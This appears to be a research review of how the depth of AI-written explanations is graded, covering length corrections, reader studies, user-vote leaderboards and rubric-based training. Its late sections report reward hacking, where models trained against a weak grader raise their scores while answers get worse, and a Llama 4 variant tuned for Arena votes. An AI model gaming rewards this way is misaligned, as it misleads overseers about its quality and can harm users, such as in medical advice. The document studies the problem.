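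The long answer may well be better, but it isn't obviously deeper. The short answer gives the main cause, and the long one mostly adds further causes. Strevens, who thinks an explanation should leave out whatever makes no difference, would question whether the long answer should mention the type of pan, since the cook presumably used the same pan for both batches.

Cao and colleagues measured how well each quality predicts the labels by picking the answer with more of that quality and checking how often the dataset also preferred it. They also estimated how much weight each quality carried in the graders' own overall choices, scaling the weights so that they average 1 when their signs are ignored.

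| Quality | Match with the datasets' labels | Weight in the graders' own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 |
| Explanatory depth | 66.1% | 0.49 |
| Depth | 64.7% | 0.27 |
| Elaboration | 64.7% | 0.49 |
| Detail level | 63.5% | 0.65 |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.80 |

Depth, elaboration and detail predict the labels almost equally well. The labels came from people, other models and benchmark rules, so the first column doesn't describe the 21 graders' choices. It also can't show which quality influenced the labels, because an answer with more detail usually has more depth and elaboration too. "Depth" here means whatever the graders took the word to mean, which in the pancake example seems close to coverage.

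Depth has the lowest weight of all 87 qualities, but this doesn't show that graders ignore it. Suppose two qualities favour the same answer in every pair and have a combined effect of 1. The data can't show which one matters, and the team's method would give each a weight of 0.5. With ten such qualities, each would get 0.1. The 87 qualities include breadth, completeness, informativeness, specificity and several others similar to depth, so they may be sharing the weight. Cao and colleagues warn that correlated qualities affect the results.

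The graders also agreed closely about which answer was deeper. Among the 19 most reliable graders, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on explanatory depth 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the correctness of the final answer. These figures cover only cases in which both graders gave a clear verdict that didn't change when the answers swapped places. Agreement on verbosity was higher still, at 96.2%. Graders might agree on depth because it is easy to recognise, or because they treat the longer answer as the deeper one.

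The relation between length and quality also depends on the dataset. The more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A grader that favors longer answers would therefore look better on Nectar than on PPE Best-of-K.

To separate depth from detail, researchers need pairs of answers in which one is deeper and the other more detailed, such as an explanation of why water boils and a list of facts about boiling water.

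### Two ways to correct for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects win rates with a regression much like the one in *Skewed Score*. It predicts whether a system's answer beats a baseline answer, based on the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so making a very long answer even longer changes the prediction little. The method then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate as if both answers were equally long.

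In an invented example, a system has an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds over the baseline. Its longer answers add another 0.69, and the instruction has no effect. The total is 0.89, so the system wins 71% of the time. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the win rate falls to 55%.

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it wrote concise or detailed answers. Correcting for length narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%, which made it harder, but not impossible, to win by being wordy. The correction also brought the ranking of systems closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers.

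HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark of medical answers, uses a simple deduction instead. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

The score runs from 0 to 1, so every 500 characters above 2,000 lower it by about 1.5 points out of 100. An answer that earns 60 points drops to 55.6 if it is 3,500 characters long and rises to 62.9 if it is 1,000. The rise happens because the formula also adds points for answers shorter than 2,000 characters, so it would give an empty answer 5.9 points.

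The report also applies a steeper rate, 0.0000784 per character, to HealthBench Hard, a set of harder questions. The deductions are large enough to change the models' ranking. The figures marked "about" below come from adding the deduction back, using the average lengths in *KMed-31B Technical Report*.

| Model | Professional: before | Professional: after | Hard: before | Hard: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
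| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 38.29 | 31.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 62 | 59.08 | about 39 | 41.21 |
| KMed-31B | about 50 | 43.10 | about 42 | 25.25 |

On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude for first place after the deduction. On HealthBench Hard, the deduction moves KMed-31B from first place to last. Its answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

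Moving the zero point from 2,000 characters would shift every answer's score by the same amount, so only the rate per character can change the order of the answers, unless some scores hit a limit. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets its zero point at the median length of the answers from ten models, which is 1,151 characters for one group of cases. An answer of 1,500 characters would lose points there but gain some on HealthBench Professional.

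### Whether corrections punish thorough answers

One objection to correcting scores for length is that some answers are long because they explain more. The correction penalizes an added cause as much as an equally long pleasantry.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Borisov and colleagues describe work by Hu and colleagues (2024), who split win rates into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't. They argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, setting the length term to zero removes some of what made the answers better.

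The rate in HealthBench Professional raises the same question. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that HealthBench Professional's developers estimated how scores change with length by comparing different levels of verbosity. A rate estimated this way includes everything an answer gains by being longer, whether from useful content or from a grader's bias toward longer answers.

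*MDIA* (2026), a paper about a medical system built from several models, compares the rubric scores of 525 answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 because they left out expected points. Those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71.

If these are scores before the deduction, answers in the middle of the two longer groups would finish with about 0.67 and 0.64. The shortest answers would stay below 0.53 even with the largest possible bonus. The deduction therefore didn't make very short answers competitive, but it cancelled the small gain from writing 4,500 characters instead of 2,500. The groups contain answers to different questions, so some of the score differences may be unrelated to length.

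The deduction also gives developers a strong reason to shorten answers. *MDIA* added instructions about length that reduced the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Under the formula, that reduction alone raises the score by 4.7 points if the shorter answers meet the same criteria.

The deduction for length is often small for a deep explanation. A 150-character sentence that supplies a missing mechanism loses 0.44 points. If the rubric gives 5 of its 50 points for the mechanism, the sentence earns 10 points out of 100, far more than it loses. But if the rubric has no criterion for the mechanism, the sentence earns nothing and still loses 0.44 points. The deduction therefore makes gaps in a rubric slightly worse, because it gives a system a reason to leave out whatever the rubric's writer didn't think of.

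One alternative is to penalise only unnecessary text, as Borisov and colleagues do for 304 simple prompts. They write the shortest answer that is correct, clear and sufficient, then count how many characters a model uses beyond it. This works for "What is the capital of Australia?" because nearly everyone agrees on what is enough. They rewrote or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. Most "why" questions would probably lead to the same disagreement, because people who disagree about what makes an explanation deep would also disagree about the shortest sufficient one.

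Developers could also compare answers of similar length, as Hu and colleagues did by matching the length of the reference answer to the answer being tested. One way is to ask every system for about 200 words. An answer would then have room for either another fact about altitude or the sentence that explains the vapour's push, and the grader could score what was included without correcting for length. The limit would have to suit the question, because 200 words may be plenty to explain boiling water but too few to explain the causes of a war.

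## Tests of what readers learn and what the explainer can do next

A grader who scores an explanation has to guess whether it would help a reader. Researchers can check by testing people after they read it. They can also test the model that wrote it by asking it to use the principle it just stated.

### Explanations for three levels of education

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 13,392 "why" questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" GPT-4 generated about 30,000 candidates, and the team removed duplicates, invalid questions and any that lay annotators didn't think they could answer. Models then explained each answer for three kinds of adult reader, with an elementary school education, a high school education or a PhD in the subject. Both studies with people used explanations from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

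In the first study, raters acting as educators read explanations of 400 questions and chose the level each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level. The majority choice of three raters matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Raters thought most of the explanations were at a high school level.

The team also collected explanations from the web for 40 questions, using sources such as Reddit for the lowest level and research papers for the highest. Raters matched 79% of these to the intended level. That comparison may favor the web explanations, because a passage from a research paper looks like graduate material even if it doesn't help a graduate understand the topic.

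GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.6 sentences for the lowest level and 8.5 for the highest, and the share of less common words rose from 43% to 55%. The share of explanations that gave a mechanism rather than a purpose rose only from 55% to 64%. Google's "featured snippets" for the same questions averaged 2.3 sentences, and 65% gave a mechanism, so a short explanation can still give one.

In the second study, people judged explanations as learners. The team recruited adults with elementary schooling, adults with a high school education, and graduates in physics and psychology. Five people from each group considered each of 40 questions. Each person first saw an explanation from a random level and said whether it introduced a concept they hadn't known. If it didn't, they got the next level up. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected to something they already knew, and if not,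 they got the next level down. An explanation counted as informative if it was both new and connected.

GPT-4 did best with readers with the least schooling, less well with high school readers and worst with graduates. Physics graduates found an explanation that was informative and written for their level on only 19% of the questions. Averaged over all the groups, the web explanations were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms.

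The 19% is weaker evidence about GPT-4 than it seems, because the team had kept only questions that laypeople thought they could answer. A physics graduate probably knows why the sky is blue, and no explanation can introduce an unknown concept to someone who already knows the whole answer. The same limit applied to the web explanations, which still did better, possibly because they included obscure details from research papers.

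Asking about new concepts also misses much of what makes an explanation deep. A reader who already knows about vapour and air pressure could learn from the explanation of boiling water how the two are related, without meeting a new concept. That reader would answer "no" to the first question, and the study would treat the explanation as too simple.

### Feeling informed and learning

Joshi and colleagues asked learners what was new to them but never tested what they had learned, which people judge poorly. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known demonstration, by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings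 fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so self-reports are least reliable for the kind of knowledge a deep explanation is supposed to give.

Those participants were rating what they already knew. Receiving an explanation may make the problem worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners who understand the observable side of a phenomenon tend to assume they understand the mechanism too. For example, a reader who has just learned that water boils at 70 °C on Everest might well feel they know why.

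*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured both what readers learned from medical summaries and how they rated them. Fifty Americans with no medical training each read three expert-written, plain-language summaries of medical research. For three other topics, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalized summary. After each summary, they took a comprehension test and rated the text on nine qualities, including how well it explained unfamiliar concepts.

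Test scores averaged 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personal ones, and all nine ratings also rose. But readers who gave higher ratings didn't score higher on the test, and no correlation between ratings and scores exceeded 0.08 in either direction. With only 50 readers, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, and the many perfect scores left little variation for the ratings to predict. The higher scores with personal summaries may have come from the conversation with the chatbot instead of the summary, or from practice, since the personal summaries always came second.

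Ratings can also fail to show which of two kinds of text teaches better. Chan and colleagues cite *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025), in which readers gave similar ratings to summaries by people and by models but understood the human ones better. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers with scientific backgrounds favoured a model's simplified summaries for "understanding" in 73 of 92 judgments. This shows that they liked the simpler text, but finding out whether they understood more would require a test.

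### What people can do after reading an explanation

A harder test is whether readers can solve problems that the explanation doesn't cover. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled trial of this kind in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, because either result then rules out half of them.

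The team scored each choice by the information it would provide:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of possible faults on the smaller side of the split. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them evenly scores 1, and a test that splits them one and seven scores 0.54. When no available test split the faults evenly, the team rescaled the scores so that the best one still earned 1.

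The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 practised without an explanation, 62 with explanations written by models, and 42 with short explanations written by experts. Everyone got feedback during practice. They then solved 15 new problems, some about circuits and others about blocked water pipes or finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference overall. The team then looked at the 56 people who had done better on their first problem. In this group, the experts' explanations improved performance on the circuits by about one standard deviation, compared with either the models' explanations or none. This effect is large enough to justify another trial, but it is a weak basis for teaching advice because it comes from an exploratory analysis with fewer than 20 people per condition.

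Three model graders had rated the models' explanations highly on qualities including depth, and Ai and colleagues conclude that such ratings don't predict learning. Their evidence is somewhat indirect. The graders used the experts' explanations as reference answers, and the paper compares the models' explanations with those from simpler prompting and older templates, some of them for other tasks, so the trial doesn't show that graders preferred the explanations that taught less. The stronger evidence against the graders is that they gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that experts had to catch before the trial.

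Learning also depends on how the reader gets the explanation. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 people and found that learning from a model's summary can produce shallower knowledge than searching the web, even when the core facts are the same. In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from found it less helpful when the writer had used a model. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might have read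 the summaries more carefully. If Melumad and Yun are right that searching for and combining sources helps people learn, a score based only on the text won't measure that benefit.

Results from one teaching tool are a poor guide to results from another. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials, with 955 students in total, of personalised learning aids built on language models. On average, the aids raised test scores by 0.53 standard deviations, but the effect in a new trial would probably fall anywhere from −0.81, a large drop in scores, to 1.88, a very large gain.

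### Prior knowledge and cost

A reader who answers correctly may have known the answer beforehand, so studies usually test readers both before and after the explanation. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), a study of 301 people learning calculus, used two equivalent quizzes and varied which one came first. This prevented repeated questions or an easier second quiz from producing a false gain. Both quizzes included problems that required people to apply what they had learned to new situations.

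Researchers also have to test readers without the explanation in front of them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some participants completed a work task with an AI assistant and others without one. Everyone then answered questions unaided, starting with what they would tell their boss was the root cause of the problem. Identifying the root cause is a better test of depth than recalling a figure from the task, which participants were also asked to do.

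Ordinary readers cost much less than expert graders, but a test can need many of them. At the reported pay and average completion time, the 50 readers in *ReLay* cost about $590 in total. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two explanations takes nearly 400 readers per explanation. A developer could afford this for a few important comparisons, but not for a dozen models on hundreds of questions.

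### When a simple explanation teaches better

In the circuit study, the experts' short explanations focused on the rule for choosing a test, while the models' explanations were longer and more elaborate. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation does harm when following it takes more effort than solving the problem.

This doesn't necessarily mean that shallow explanations teach better. "Choose the test that splits the possible faults in half" is short, but it contains the principle that also applies to water pipes. Strevens, who wants explanations to leave out whatever makes no difference, might well call it the deeper explanation.

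Depth sometimes conflicts with what the reader needs. A cook on a mountain who only wants edible pasta needs to know to boil it for longer, and an explanation of vapour pressure would be a distraction. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues found that the value of extra reasoning varies with the subject. They had two models write messages of about 20 words, either from a complete logical proof or from only the facts it started from. Seven experts compared the results. For warnings to drone pilots, the messages based on full proofs won 82.5% of the comparisons and lost 7.5%. For biology explanations aimed at 15-year-olds, they won 17.5% and lost 45%. The experts judged what would suit the reader, so these results aren't evidence about learning, and 20 words leaves little room for depth.

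The test questions largely determine which explanation scores better. Readers given a list of facts can outscore readers given a mechanism on a test of recall, so a developer who wants readers' scores to reflect an explanation's depth has to ask about cases the explanation doesn't mention, like the pressurised hut.

### Asking the explainer to use its own principle

The same kinds of question can go to the model that wrote the explanation. If depth is the ability to answer "what if" questions, as Hitchcock and Woodward argue, this is an obvious thing to try. For the explanation of boiling water, an examiner might ask:

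| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | Why does the water have to be hotter at sea level? | Its vapour has to push harder to match the air |
| Changed condition | A storm lowers the air pressure at the hut. What happens to the boiling temperature? | It falls |
| Application | How can a power station keep water liquid at 300 °C? | By keeping it under very high pressure |

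Unlike an open explanation, most of these have answers that a program or a non-expert could check.

Models have often failed such questions. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other models frequently gave wrong answers to questions about model-generated text. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models state a concept correctly but fail to use it. They call such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

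They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. A person who can define a haiku correctly, for example, can almost certainly recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, an examiner can infer much less from a correct definition.

The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept it defined correctly, a model also had to classify examples, generate an example and edit one. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the team doubled the rate so that 1 means the model did no better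 than guessing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on LessWrong, removes the doubling and gives rates of 0.28 for classification and 0.20 each for generation and editing. The classification rate is right, but the other two are too low because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate. They report a standard error of about 0.09 for the model with a generation rate of 0.62, which matches an ordinary error rate on the 32 examples each model generated. A doubled rate would have a standard error of about 0.17. The same check gives the same result for editing. The models therefore got about 28% of the classifications wrong and about 40% of the other tasks.

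The critique's more important objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Some of the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts judged which biases the posts showed. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with some of those labels. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people would fail. The critique speculates that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for rhyme schemes and less certain for biases.

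The paper's two automatic tests are weaker evidence. In one, a model generates an example of a concept and later judges whether it fits the concept. In the other, the model writes new questions related to one it has answered correctly, answers them and grades its own answers. On the same scale, where 1 means guessing, the overall rates were 0.22 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. Two tests of the same weakness should rank models similarly, but Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had by far the worst rates on the first test and were among the best three of nine on the second.

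Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 rate a lower bound because a model that wrongly approves its own mistake doesn't add to it. But the test also tells models to write slightly wrong answers. A model that accidentally writes a correct answer and then grades it as correct would add to the rate, even though it only failed to follow an instruction.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. When the team required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. So two or three good answers to follow-up questions may not be enough to show that a model can use its own explanation.

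### Whether follow-ups grade the explanation or its author

A model might answer the question about boiling with the list of facts, then answer all three questions in the table correctly. It would evidently know the mechanism, but somebody who read only the list still wouldn't. Another model might give the mechanism, perhaps from memory, and then get the question about the storm wrong, which wouldn't make its explanation any worse.

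Follow-up questions therefore grade the model that wrote the explanation, not the explanation. In the potemkin study, 94.2% of the definitions were correct, and the models' failures on follow-ups don't make those definitions any worse. A reader could still use GPT-4o's explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme to write a verse that rhymes. For a textbook or a search summary, where the reader gets only the text, a developer should grade the text. For a tutor that students can question, follow-ups measure an ability the students need, which is continuing the explanation.

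A developer can test the text by putting the same questions to a different reader, either a person or a weaker model, who can use only the text to answer them.

### Weaker models as readers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teach2Eval*, scored 26 models by how much they helped four small models, each with one to two billion parameters. A "student" model answered a multiple-choice question. The "teacher" then judged the answer and gave guidance, and the student tried again, for three rounds. The teacher's score was the average gain:

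score = average over students of (accuracy after three rounds − accuracy before)

The best teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, raised its students' accuracy by 10.07 percentage points, and the worst by 0.91. Models that answered the questions more accurately themselves weren't always better teachers. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy on its own, 79.23%, but raised its students' accuracy by only 6.85 points. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 75.03% on its own and raised its students' accuracy by 8.31 points.

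These gains may have little to do with explanation. The teacher sees the question, though not the options, so it can work out the answer and pass it on. A student can also discard an option the teacher calls wrong and guess again. On a question with four options, that guess would be right a third of the time, while the best teacher got students to correct only 20.89% of their wrong answers after one round. Zhou and colleagues validated the scores against two leaderboards, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.92. This is good evidence that the scores reflect general ability, but the leaderboards don't measure the quality of explanations.

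*TeachBench* (2026) gives its teacher models the points of knowledge to cover but not the questions the student will face, so they can't just pass on the answers. The student has to apply what it read to problems the teacher didn't see, which makes this much closer to a test of the explanation. The best teacher, Qwen3-235B, raised the student's accuracy by 7.63 points.

A model can take the place of a human reader to test whether an explanation contains what a reader needs. The model must be unable to answer the test question without the explanation, and most models already know, for example, why water boils sooner on a mountain. Developers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. They could have one model explain a fictional lamp that dims in dry air because moisture carries its current, then ask the reader model what the lamp would do in a steamy bathroom. If the reader model answers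 correctly only after reading the explanation, the answer very probably came from the text.

A model is a much worse substitute for a human reader when testing whether people would follow an explanation, keep reading it or remember it a week later. A long answer that tires a person may give a model no trouble, and length is one of the likelier reasons the models' explanations didn't help in the circuit study. Small models, by contrast, may fail because they read badly. Before relying on a model reader, a developer should have people read a sample of the same explanations and answer the same questions, then check that the explanations that help the model most also help people most.

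## Evidence from user votes and from training on grades

Testing readers requires recruiting them and choosing questions carefully. Services with many users can collect judgments far more cheaply by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had collected more than 82 million such votes by June 2026.

Developers also use grades to train models. A grader's mistakes then do more harm, because they affect how the next model writes as well as how it ranks.

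### From votes to a ranking

Each vote compares only two models, so platforms combine votes with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every model a strength, β, and predicts how often one model will beat another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so their strengths differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, a difference of about 0.41. The differences add up to about 1.50, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even if nobody compared them. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174 to put them on the scale used for chess ratings, which puts A about 261 points ahead of C.

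The formula assumes that one number can describe each model. If voters preferred A to B and B to C, but also preferred C's short answers to A's long ones, no set of strengths would fit the votes.

### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to rank models on long answers about scientific literature. Users asked their own questions, about a third of which called for an explanation of a concept. Two randomly chosen models answered each question from the same 30 retrieved passages, in plain text with citations, and the user voted without knowing which models had written the answers.

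The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The paper reports 20,832 votes in all. On a sample of 400 pairs, a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. Voters who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time.

Model graders predicted the votes much less accurately. On 2,000 pairs without ties, OpenAI's o3 picked the researchers' choice 65.1% of the time and GPT-5 at most 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between models and people is probably real, because the researchers reached 82% even though they could also answer "tie" or "both bad", which makes an exact match harder.

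These graders date from 2025, but newer ones still have biases. In September 2026 Arena reported that model graders prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This bias can't explain much of o3's poor result, because o3 wrote an answer in only about 5% of SciArena's comparisons.

o3 also finished first on the leaderboard, 25 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. If the ratings use the usual chess scale, o3 would win about 54% of votes between the two. Claude had taken part in only 341 comparisons, so a lead of that size could easily be chance.

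SciArena no longer takes votes. Ai2, the institute that ran it, announced in an update to its project page, *SciArena* (2025), that the site would close on 15 July 2026. The update gives a total of 3,919 votes from 1,693 users, which probably leaves out the votes of the recruited researchers. The data remain public and are still useful for testing graders, but the ranking has no models from 2026.

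### What voters can and cannot check

Users left 985 comments explaining their votes. The most common reason was the quality of the citations (23.4%), followed by "completeness and depth" (19.1%) and whether the answer addressed the question (16.3%). Only 5.0% of the reasons concerned factual accuracy. The "completeness and depth" category includes both broader coverage and deeper explanation of mechanisms, so the comments don't show how much voters valued depth alone.

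The low figure for accuracy could mean that the answers had few errors or that voters didn't notice them. A voter can easily see whether an answer is on topic and readable, and a researcher can often check a citation. In SciArena, citations that didn't support the text made an answer less likely to win. In Search Arena, a similar site with voters from the general public, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones.

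Voters who don't know the subject find it much harder to notice a missing reason or a false one, such as the story about oxygen. Even specialists have this problem outside their own fields. When three of SciArena's developers reviewed 150 votes from the public, they couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. They considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

In July 2026, Arena compared votes with factual accuracy. Models with search tools checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Popularity and accuracy were only weakly related, and most of the top-voted models lost points when accuracy counted towards the ranking. Answers to questions that needed a web search averaged nearly ten checkable claims, of which 89% were true, leaving about one false claim per answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic"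 and may not match what is most useful to people.

### Questions from real users

SciArena's users wrote their own questions, while most benchmark developers invent theirs. *DRACO* adapted its tasks from real requests. Its developers sampled 1,000 that people had sent to Perplexity's research system in September and October 2025, choosing ones where the user seemed unhappy with an earlier answer. A language model removed personal details, made vague requests specific and broadened many of them. It then filtered out requests without clear standards of success, and the developers drew the final 100 tasks from the rest.

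The rewriting could turn a request for an explanation into a request for facts. One user wrote a string of phrases about industrial automation, including "how govt initiatives drive demand". The final task was to say how Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme increased demand for robots, and to cite specific policy measures, investment targets or regulatory changes. A list of these could meet much of that request without explaining why demand grew.

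DRACO's topics are therefore good evidence of what people want researched, but not its wording, which doesn't reliably show how they ask. DRACO's filter may also have removed many good "why" questions, since it kept only tasks on which experts would agree about what makes a good answer. Experts who invent questions, as in ResearchRubrics, can aim a question at a particular mechanism, but it may be one that few people would ask about.

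Perplexity's own system came first with 70.5%, and the best system from another company, Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools, scored 59.8%. The design worked against Perplexity in some ways, because the requests came from its dissatisfied users and experts had to revisit any rubric on which its system scored above 90%. But Perplexity knows these kinds of requests better than its competitors do, so the lead means little until another group repeats the comparison.

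The scores also depended on the grader. Perplexity's best system scored 50.4% when graded by GPT-5.2 and 75.5% when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of systems barely changed between graders, and the DRACO paper describes it as stable, but OpenAI's o3 system and Claude Opus 4.5 did change places.

### Rubric scores as rewards

Once a ranking matters commercially, developers have a reason to train for it. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena changed its rules as a result.

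Developers can train on rubric scores more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write ones like the rest.

Suppose a model trains on the earlier boiling rubric, with 5 points for the mechanism and 2 for each of three facts. It writes four answers that omit the mechanism and score 2, 4, 4 and 6 out of 11. Training favours the answer with all three facts because it scores above the average of 4. The 5 points for the mechanism have no effect until the model writes an answer that includes it, or the grader mistakenly gives credit for it.

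Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Larger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. One science question was whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right answer and 5 for explaining it by the polarity of the two liquids. The reference answer gives no reason, so the model that wrote the rubric must have added the polarity criterion.

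The best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, over training on a single overall rating. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from learning to write the kind of answers it scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is firmer evidence because its questions have fixed answers, but it doesn't show that the explanations improved.

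A second experiment suggests that about two-thirds of the improvement came from giving the grader a reference answer, and the rest from turning that answer into a rubric. Training on a plain rating gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Adding the reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning the reference into a rubric raised it to 35.9%.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the reward rose but the answers did not improve. They trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

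With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. About a sixth of all the wrongly credited cases directly rewarded shallow explanations, because the answer made the necessary claim but left out the reason or qualification that the criterion also required.

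The second problem, the rubrics, remained even with a better grader. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. When it saw the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the training mostly improved coverage.

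*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria that doctors had written. After training, a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria for whether the answer made the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model responded to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

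Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length wasn't the whole problem. The paper attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria. Before training, merely naming a relevant item raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

In both studies the independent judges were models, and they didn't always agree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models compare answers without a rubric:

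| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The evidence that training made answers worse is fairly strong in medicine, where these judges, the panel and the doctors' criteria all give the same result. In science, the verdict depends almost entirely on which model is the judge. In writing, rubric training seems to have helped.

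### Training on human approval

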